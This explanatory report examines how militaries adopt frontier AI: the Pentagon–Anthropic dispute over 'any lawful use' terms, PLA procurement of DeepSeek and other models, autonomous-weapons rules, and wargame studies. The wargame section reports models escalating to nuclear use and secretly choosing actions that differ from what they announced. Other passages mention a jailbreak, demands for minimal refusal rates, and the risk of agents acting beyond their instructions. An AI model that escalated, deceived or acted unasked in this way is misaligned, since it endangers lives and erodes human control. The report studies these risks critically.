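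Press reports in April described a similar compromise with Google. The contract reportedly says the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

Many more people use GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later opened to other companies' models. The Pentagon says about 1.3 million of its staff had used it by May 2026. Most of this use is probably office work such as drafting and research. However, a platform with several models makes each supplier easier to replace, so any one developer is less able to insist on limits.

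### The government's argument

The government's case has three premises:

1. Voters choose the leaders who command the armed forces, and can remove them. They can't remove the head of an AI company.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use makes a decision that belongs to those leaders.
3. A refusal during an operation could cost lives, and commanders can't plan around a limit whose meaning the supplier might dispute.

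*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates.

The first premise is right, but it doesn't mean that a company must sell, because a government can command its army and still have to find a willing supplier.

The second premise depends on how easily the military can switch to another vendor. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many others. If so, Anthropic's refusal was inconvenient for the Pentagon but could not block the uses Anthropic objected to. In February 2026, though, the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, so for a while it did depend on one company's consent.

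The third premise is the most important and the least well supported. Anthropic's two contractual limits could not have stopped Claude in the middle of a battle, because the company couldn't see or control the installed model. A refusal trained into the model could have, but an "any lawful use" clause removes only the contractual limits and leaves trained refusals in place. A military worried about refusals in combat would need a model that rarely refuses, which may be why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for one with "minimal refusal rates".

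Contractual limits can still delay decisions in a crisis, because an officer who is unsure whether a use is allowed may hesitate or call a lawyer. If the military had to phone Anthropic for exceptions, as Michael claims, that would be a serious flaw. The obvious remedy is to agree on the exceptions in advance.

### The developer's argument

Anthropic's first argument was that the law lags behind what AI can do. Existing surveillance law is based on the assumption that it takes many people to go through large amounts of information about Americans. A model can do much of that work cheaply, so data that once had limited use can now reveal a great deal about millions of people. This is a good reason to change the law. It is less clear whether it entitles a company to fill the gap in the meantime, since companies are not elected.

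Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits on military use came from its knowledge, as the developer, of how these models behave and where they fail. He thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Developers have information that buyers lack, such as the results of internal tests. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each model before using it, and the military knows more about its targets, its weapons and the alternatives.

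Knowing a product's limits doesn't usually give the maker a right to forbid its use. An aircraft manufacturer states a maximum load, and a commander may exceed it in an emergency at his own risk. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to disclose what its model does badly, and the military would make the final decision. The comparison works less well for surveillance, where the people at risk are citizens who don't know about the decision.

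The claim that a company may decline a sale has the most support. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both treated the choice of supplier as a matter for the government, and neither suggested that Anthropic had broken the law by refusing. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. A company can still refuse if the penalty covers only Pentagon work. If the penalty also cuts the company off from every business that works with the military, as Hegseth's announcement would have done, refusing costs it much more.

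Even a protected right to refuse is a weak check when there are many suppliers. If each company has a 70% chance of refusing some dangerous use, the chance that the military can't get the model from anyone falls from 70% with one supplier to about 6% with eight that decide independently. Real companies don't decide independently, and staff at one may influence another. For example, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

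### Two hard cases

One lawful but unreliable military use of AI is a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to choose its own targets. No US law bans such weapons outright. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military decides whether the model is good enough. Officials have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that kills their own troops, and they can compare it with the weapons they already have. They have weaker reasons to worry about errors that mostly harm foreign civilians or failures that testing didn't reveal. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer decides, and it has little reason to approve a use that brings in little revenue and poses a large risk to its reputation. It might keep a ban long after the model had become safer than the alternatives.

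Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set the limits alone. The developer should have to share its test results, and someone outside the chain of command should test the weapon before the military fields it. The military should then make the decision, because it will bear the responsibility. A developer that still objects can refuse to sell future models, which is very different from interrupting one in use.

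The second case is a use whose legality is disputed. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data about Americans, from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. Courts have not clearly settled whether the warrant requirement applies to purchased data. A model could combine this data with other records to build a profile of almost anyone.

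"Any lawful use" is much weaker here, because the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Their opinions are often secret, and people who don't know the government is watching them can't sue. A developer's limit at least gives someone outside the government a reason to object. But it's a poor substitute for a court, and Claude Gov's design meant Anthropic would not have seen a violation.

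The government's argument is therefore stronger for weapons than for surveillance. In a battle, delay is dangerous and commanders are, at least in principle, accountable for the result. Large-scale surveillance of Americans rarely requires decisions within minutes, and it can weaken the elections and courts that are supposed to hold the government accountable.

### What Congress could decide

Congress could resolve most of this by law. It could define mass surveillance with AI and require a warrant for it, including when agencies buy the data. It could also require human approval before an AI system uses lethal force, or set a standard that such systems must meet. Developers would then have less reason to write their own limits, and an "any lawful use" clause would be safer because the law would contain the limits.

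Congress could also amend FASCSA so that a supplier counts as a supply chain risk only if it has a hostile or deceptive purpose. The Pentagon could still use an ordinary contract termination to drop a supplier whose terms it disliked.

Congress usually sets such rules in the annual defence authorisation act, a military policy bill that it almost always passes. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would restrict autonomous killing, domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. Congress could add it to the 2027 act. The Vanguard USA mentions another Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. These reports would help Congress learn how often models fail or refuse, but they wouldn't determine who may forbid a particular military use.

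In late November the two sides were still arguing over the meaning of "manipulate" in a 2018 procurement law. A full-court ruling could overturn or uphold Anthropic's designation, but it would not settle whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a person's approval.

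## What the Chinese military buys from AI companies

Most of the public evidence about the PLA's dealings with Chinese AI companies comes from PLA procurement notices and from patents and papers by military researchers. There is no record comparable to the emails, sworn statements and court rulings that came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates it to 2007, under Hu Jintao, and calls it a pillar of Xi Jinping's defence policy. The policy opens military procurement to civilian suppliers, partly for their technology and partly to make the old state-owned defence companies compete. Officials now use the name less in public, but their aims are the same.

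The PLA wants AI for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. In its account, an army modernises by adding first machinery, then networks and data, and finally AI that turns the data into faster decisions and more precise strikes. Under its doctrine, the PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting communications, sensors and command posts, which AI could help find. The PLA also hopes software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

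### Selling, using and directing

People often run together three relations between the PLA and an AI company:

- The company sells to the PLA. It signs a contract, gets paid and knows who the customer is.
- The PLA uses the company's openly published model. Anyone can download the weights, so the company may earn nothing and may not even know.
- The PLA directs the company, by deciding what it builds, how its models behave or who gets them.

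One project can involve several companies in different ways. If a contractor sells the PLA a planning system that runs on a DeepSeek model, the contractor is a military supplier, but DeepSeek may have had no part in the sale.

Even when the PLA simply buys a system, it can be unclear whether the military or the supplier proposed it. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", which would adjust the use of weapons in real time during combat at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to build one, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Six days is very short for a whole procurement, so the two sides had probably been in contact before the study came out, though the timing doesn't show which side proposed the project.

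### What the tenders ask for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined over 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger set, translated them with the model, and then read many themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes data management and virtual reality, which means far fewer than 9,000 of the requests are for anything like a frontier model. The dataset excludes classified purchases and contains no requests for major weapons systems.

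The requests they describe include:

- Software that follows news and social media around the world and predicts unrest or political tension.
- Tools that combine satellite, radar, video or sonar data to find and track ships, submarines and satellites.
- A system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
- A deepfake system with a searchable library of faces, voices and scenes, and other tools to detect deepfakes.
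- Surveillance equipment for bases, including one order for more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones.
- A tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly the PLA's own staff.

Most of the budgets are small, and the deadlines are often only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as the PLA experimenting with many things and expecting some to fail. A developer can't train a leading model from scratch on a small budget in three months, so these suppliers must mostly be adapting existing technology.

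### Who wins the contracts

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they show that the PLA found a supplier. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72%) reported no state ownership on their websites, and those 243 won 764 contracts in total.

| | Suppliers with at least two contracts | Known value | Share of known value | Average contract |
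|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| No reported state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Most of the suppliers are companies without reported state ownership, and they get about a quarter of the money. The shares are approximate because over a fifth of the notices list no value.

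McFaul and colleagues expect that many of these companies have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, was founded by a former senior engineer at a state aircraft institute and took investment from two regional governments. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

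The most successful of these sellers make speech software, tools for satellite data, and drones. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech and language company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, while the largest state-owned supplier won 90.

The PLA notices that give a value total a modest $535.5 million, while the ceilings on the Pentagon's four July 2025 contracts total $800 million. The comparison is rough because the PLA's secret contracts may be much larger and the American companies may receive far less than the ceilings. But no public evidence suggests that the PLA is paying for frontier training runs.

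### DeepSeek and other language models

In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents represent a tiny part of its buying.

Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that is cleared for classified work and builds mainly on Huawei chips. DeepSeek itself would have had trouble bidding, because many PLA tenders require a company to have operated for at least three years and DeepSeek was founded in 2023.

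Reuters published its own review at the same time, which the Taipei Times carried. It found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters had seen Jamestown's findings in advance, so the two reviews are not fully independent, and it could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders. Reuters also reported that researchers in Xi'an claimed their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't confirm this, and the speed is not evidence that the assessments were good.

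CSET's more recent work covers a wider range of models. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek:

- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber range, which is a practice network for hackers and defenders, that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
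- In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the US bars from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models.
- In August 2025, a unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, image comparison and the analysis of flight paths.
- Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

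McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. The requests alone don't support a conclusion that strong, and they acknowledge that they can't make comprehensive claims about adoption from their documents.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives added more records in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a notice from October 2024 called for models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on a military office network. The PLA was therefore interested in such models before DeepSeek's worldwide success in January 2025. Another notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and used the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui request. These two requests may be stages of one purchase or copies of a standard text, so each tender is not necessarily a separate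 project.

Military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for running on weaker Chinese chips and suggest using it in electronic warfare. Others at an army artillery academy found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones, and found that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes produced risky output, such as overly aggressive target choices. The Jamestown Foundation also mentions concerns about leaks, tampering and tests with unreliably small samples.

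### A model sold for war

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, sells Tianji, a language model made for military customers. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the company launched Tianji in 2023 for planning missions, allocating forces and compiling intelligence. DataExa claims to have customers across the PLA. It says one command centre used Tianji to cut its attack sequence, from assessing the threat through to assessing the damage, to 8 seconds. In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw.

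Almost all of this comes from DataExa's own marketing, but a procurement document shows the company supplying a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly a military university. So DataExa very probably sells to the PLA, but the 8-second figure is an advertising claim. Tianji comes in versions with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, all sizes in which Alibaba has released Qwen, and it can work with DeepSeek. DataExa may therefore be at least partly adapting other companies' open models.

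### How much the evidence shows

A tender shows what a unit wanted when it posted the notice, but the unit may have found no supplier, received something that didn't work, or dropped the system after one trial. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. There is better evidence of office and laboratory use. A senior aircraft designer who had worked on two of the PLA's fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

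There is stronger evidence that the Chinese military (the PLA) uses generative AI than that it buys it. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work, but that the PLA had only "likely" bought generative AI for that purpose.

A military can use a company's model without the company's help, and American models are the clearest examples. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 papers and patents, describes researchers who trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one case, a PLA unit linked to intelligence and cyber operations had GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then used them to train a Chinese model for military networks, according to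 Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and such papers don't show that it works for the PLA, just as a tender that names DeepSeek isn't enough to show that DeepSeek does.

The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. The department's statement included no evidence, and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions. The claim may rest on intelligence that the government can't publish, but the public tenders don't show that DeepSeek was willing.

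### What would show that the PLA directs a laboratory

A contract that pays a frontier laboratory to train or retrain a model to a military specification would be stronger evidence of direction. So would PLA access to model weights that the company withholds from everyone else, officers with a say in research plans or release dates, or an order to move staff and chips from commercial to military work.

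The closest thing to this on the public record concerns Zhipu. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the House committees said that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. But they did not say what the visitors discussed, and a customer asking for technical help would also visit more than once. The report has a classified annex, which may contain more. The committees also want Congress to back American alternatives to Chinese models, so they had a reason to make the visits look as bad as possible.

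No public document shows the PLA asking an AI company for "minimal refusal rates", as the Pentagon asked OpenAI. The PLA could be making similar requests without the public knowing, since no Chinese news organisation could sue it to obtain its contracts.

### Could a Chinese developer refuse?

Chinese companies don't have to bid for ordinary military contracts, but many want to. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for at least one. They explain that a small public contract can lead to subsidies, prestige and secret contracts with better margins.

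Other Chinese laws give companies less choice. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, including work by military agencies. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after declaring a mobilisation, though it isn't clear that this would cover model weights. The US can compel companies too, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The main legal difference is that Anthropic could ask an independent court to overturn its punishment.

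A developer can also try to bar military use through its licence, as DeepSeek did with the original V3 in December 2024. A month later, it released R1 under a standard open-source licence with no such limit. The V3 restriction would have been hard to enforce, because DeepSeek couldn't see who was running the model and would have had to sue the ruling party's army.

No Chinese frontier laboratory is publicly known to have refused to work with the PLA. This is weak evidence that none has, because a company can refuse quietly by not bidding. Companies with foreign customers have a reason to avoid military work. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, Asia Times reported, which restricts their access to US defence contracts and hurts their reputation abroad. A public refusal like Anthropic's seems much less likely from a company that hosts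 a party committee and needs the state's permission to launch a chatbot.

Refusing to supply the PLA with an open-weight model makes little practical difference, because the PLA can download it and hire a contractor to adapt it. Refusal would matter more if Chinese laboratories kept their best weights private, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship, because the PLA would then have to ask the laboratory for the model.

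## What changes when armies rely on frontier models

A frontier model's mistakes are more dangerous the closer its output is to a weapon. The harm can range from a wasted afternoon, if the model gets a date wrong in a memo, to the death of a family, if it puts the wrong building on a target list. The decision people keep for themselves also depends on how close the output is to a weapon.

| Use | What the model does | What a person still decides | How an error could kill |
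|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafts, summarises, writes code | Whether to use the result | Rarely, for example through a bug in safety-critical software |
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts reports and images, flags patterns | What to believe and pass on | A false report leads to a bad decision later |
| Planning | Proposes and compares plans | Which plan to follow | The plan misses a danger |
| Target selection | Suggests and ranks targets | Whether to approve each target | Someone approves a wrong target |
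| Autonomous weapons | Picks and attacks targets | Whether, where and when to switch the weapon on | The weapon attacks the wrong thing before anyone can stop it |
| Nuclear warning and command | Could interpret an alarm or suggest responses | Whether an attack is real and how to respond | A false alarm or bad advice leads to a nuclear strike |

The Pentagon has fairly strict rules for some of its office work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified and requires human approval for changes to safety-critical functions. The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to help manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A mistake there could expose a secret or keep information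 from a unit that needs it.

A person formally makes the decisions in planning and target selection, but the model has already shaped what that person sees. For example, a commander who picks from three plans proposed by a model can't pick a fourth that the model left out.

Autonomous weapons are older than chatbots and don't need a model like Claude. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 can also choose and attack targets without an operator. Some American drones could probably do the same, but their users don't allow it. Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks.

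*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US and China also said so together in 2024. A leader could keep that promise and still rely on a model's summary of whether an attack is under way.

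### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026. At the time, Claude was available on classified military networks, largely through Maven, a platform from the data company Palantir.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, first reported that the military used Claude in the raid. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Anthropic would not say whether Claude had played a part in any specific operation, according to WRGA News. The later court case makes the report more credible, since Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to what appears to be this use.

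Nobody has said publicly what Claude did in the raid. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the model's role in planning and carrying out the operation. That role could have been anything from summarising documents to proposing targets. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*, but no public evidence connects any of these deaths to a model's output.

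The evidence about Iran is weaker. TechSpot states that the military used Anthropic's models during the conflict there, but gives no source or details. This is plausible, because the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems when the article was published. Just Security describes the war as an example of AI automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires, but doesn't say which models the military used.

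### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first version dates from November 2012, according to Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.
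- An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further help.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires all of them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Before development, an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless it is exempt, as cyber weapons are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for the review but did not ban the weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes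 ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. "Specific group" is also vague. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, software is choosing targets when the commander thought that choice was his.

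A bigger gap for frontier models is that the rules apply to weapons. If a language model recommends a target, an officer approves it and an ordinary missile hits it, nothing in that chain is an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spent ten seconds deciding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the model under review, but reviewers would have to examine software that changes far more often than a missile does.

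President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a revised version, so the 2023 text is the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it.

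A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that rewriting the rules quickly could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the danger if the new rules shortened testing or limited operators' judgment (Gallego, 2026). Congress may also write some of the rules itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defence bill is more specific than the House's, which leaves more to the Pentagon.

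Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). If the new directive arrives after the services have chosen their designs, reviewers will find it harder to reject them.

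### Will the person notice a mistake?

A human decision is a safeguard only if the person would sometimes reject the machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice too readily, or to stop looking for problems the machine hasn't flagged.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

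Suppose, for illustration, that officers review 1,000 strikes that would endanger civilians and behave like these students. Without an aid, they would miss 3%, or 30 strikes. With an aid that flags 950 of the 1,000, they would miss 41% of the other 50, or about 20, so the aid would save lives despite the bias. But if it flagged only 800, perhaps because the enemy had changed its behaviour, they would miss 41% of the other 200, or 82.

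Trained officers may do better than students, and tired ones under fire may do worse. Either way, the Pentagon would need to test the model and the officer together, including on cases where the model is wrong, because testing them separately wouldn't show whether each catches the other's errors.

### Models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what models recommend in a crisis. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

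Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Later papers describe the result differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive. Both papers report that the models' choices changed with the details of the scenario.

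Kenneth Payne's own study had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides:

1. assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move;
2. announced what they intended to do;
3. secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

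The game offered 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, it occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action had been replaced.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times after an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

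Deadlines seemed to strongly affect GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The sample is also small. If a model playing against itself counts as two appearances, each model appeared only 14 times, so one appearance changes its rate by seven percentage points.

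The newest study, by the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, is much larger but simpler. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to get 9,514 questions, and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. No model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

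The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

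Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games but never recommended using them in the larger study. One reason is that each game has many turns. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's study. That is still far below 86%, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the game itself, where the opponent also escalates and a losing side has few other ways to win. The two studies also used different versions of Claude.

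### From a game to a real headquarters

These experiments can show that a model sometimes recommends a nuclear strike, which conditions make this more likely, and whether its advice is stable, but not how often a real government would follow that advice. A real leader can consult advisers, call allies and take time to ask for more information, but the multiple-choice questions left out many of these options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

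The models may also treat a wargame as a game. Payne's scenarios gave them a rival to beat, and in some scenarios a country that backed down could lose its allies. People take risks in games that they would not take with real cities at stake, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Neither Payne nor the CSIS study had human players face the same choices, so it isn't clear how much of the aggression comes from the models and how much from the set-up.

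The finding about unstable advice is probably the one that applies best to real military use. It doesn't depend on whether the model treats the crisis as real, and an officer who asks a question once sees one confident answer and none of the others the model might have given. A headquarters could easily reduce the problem by asking several times and showing the officer how much the answers vary. This wouldn't catch an error that the model makes every time. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent advice on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

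### How military demand can change a model

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", though both deny that the final contract includes the phrase. The Intercept says it requested only final contracts and that none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

A developer can make a model refuse less by switching off the separate filters that screen requests, giving the model standing instructions about who its users are, or training it further on examples of compliance. The first two changes are easy to reverse. Further training changes the model's weights and may also weaken refusals that the developer did not mean to remove.

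The military's reply is that refusals can cause deaths too. For example, a model might refuse to tell a medic how to treat soldiers exposed to nerve gas because the question mentions a chemical weapon. In Trump's June memorandum, the White House said that the armed forces need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". This is a good argument for removing mistaken refusals. It doesn't justify minimizing all refusals, because the model would then also help plan an attack on prisoners, which a soldier would have a duty to refuse to do.

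A contract could set both a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum refusal rate for clearly unlawful ones. China's chatbot tests already set limits in both directions, though for political and offensive content. Lawyers would have to write the test questions, and many real requests would fall between the two categories. Even so, two limits would be better than a single target that rewards a model for agreeing to everything.

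The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or significantly change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army understandably doesn't want a supplier to switch off its software during a battle, but the rule also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can't fix it until officials agree. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year.

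The military can also change some models without the developer. According to TechSpot, Nvidia and Reflection AI, two of the companies that signed classified agreements in 2026, focus on open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify itself. It could lower a model's refusal rate without asking anyone outside the department.

Classified versions also get less outside scrutiny. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak for Fable 5 because they could use the model. University researchers without clearances can't use a version on a secret network. The government plans its own tests. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the models the military uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the June memorandum orders common testing methods. Government testers know more about military tasks than outsiders do, but they work for the organisation that wants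 to use the model.

### Accidents in war

Military use could increase the wider risk from AI by causing an accident that starts or expands a war. Older automation has caused fatal accidents. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the systems misclassified the aircraft as missiles. People were supervising the batteries but had very little time to question what their screens showed.

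Those were friendly aircraft, and the allies could explain the mistake to each other, but a rival might not believe the explanation. Payne built this problem into his game by telling only one side that an action was an accident. If hundreds of units use the same frontier model, they may also all make the same mistake on the same day, which would look even more deliberate than a mistake caused by one misread radar screen.

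For this to happen, a model's error must reach a weapon or a leader before anyone with independent information has time to stop it. Today's known uses mostly don't meet this condition, because staff have hours or days to check a summary or a plan. Target selection in a fast war comes much closer to meeting it. Governments could lower the risk by requiring a second source that doesn't depend on the same model, and by refusing to use models for decisions made in minutes. These measures are difficult to adopt because armies want AI largely for its speed.

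An accident could also involve loss of control, if an AI agent with access to military systems took actions its operators had not asked for. The June memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct what they do. How well this works will depend on whether the Pentagon tests what a model does without instructions, in addition to how closely it follows them.

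### Habits that spread to civilian models

A second possibility is that military work changes the models everyone else uses. A developer that learns to make a model refuse less might use the same methods or training data for its commercial products. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and there are reasons to doubt it. Developers can keep separate versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The Pentagon also accounts for a tiny share of their revenue, and business customers don't want a model that helps their staff break the law.

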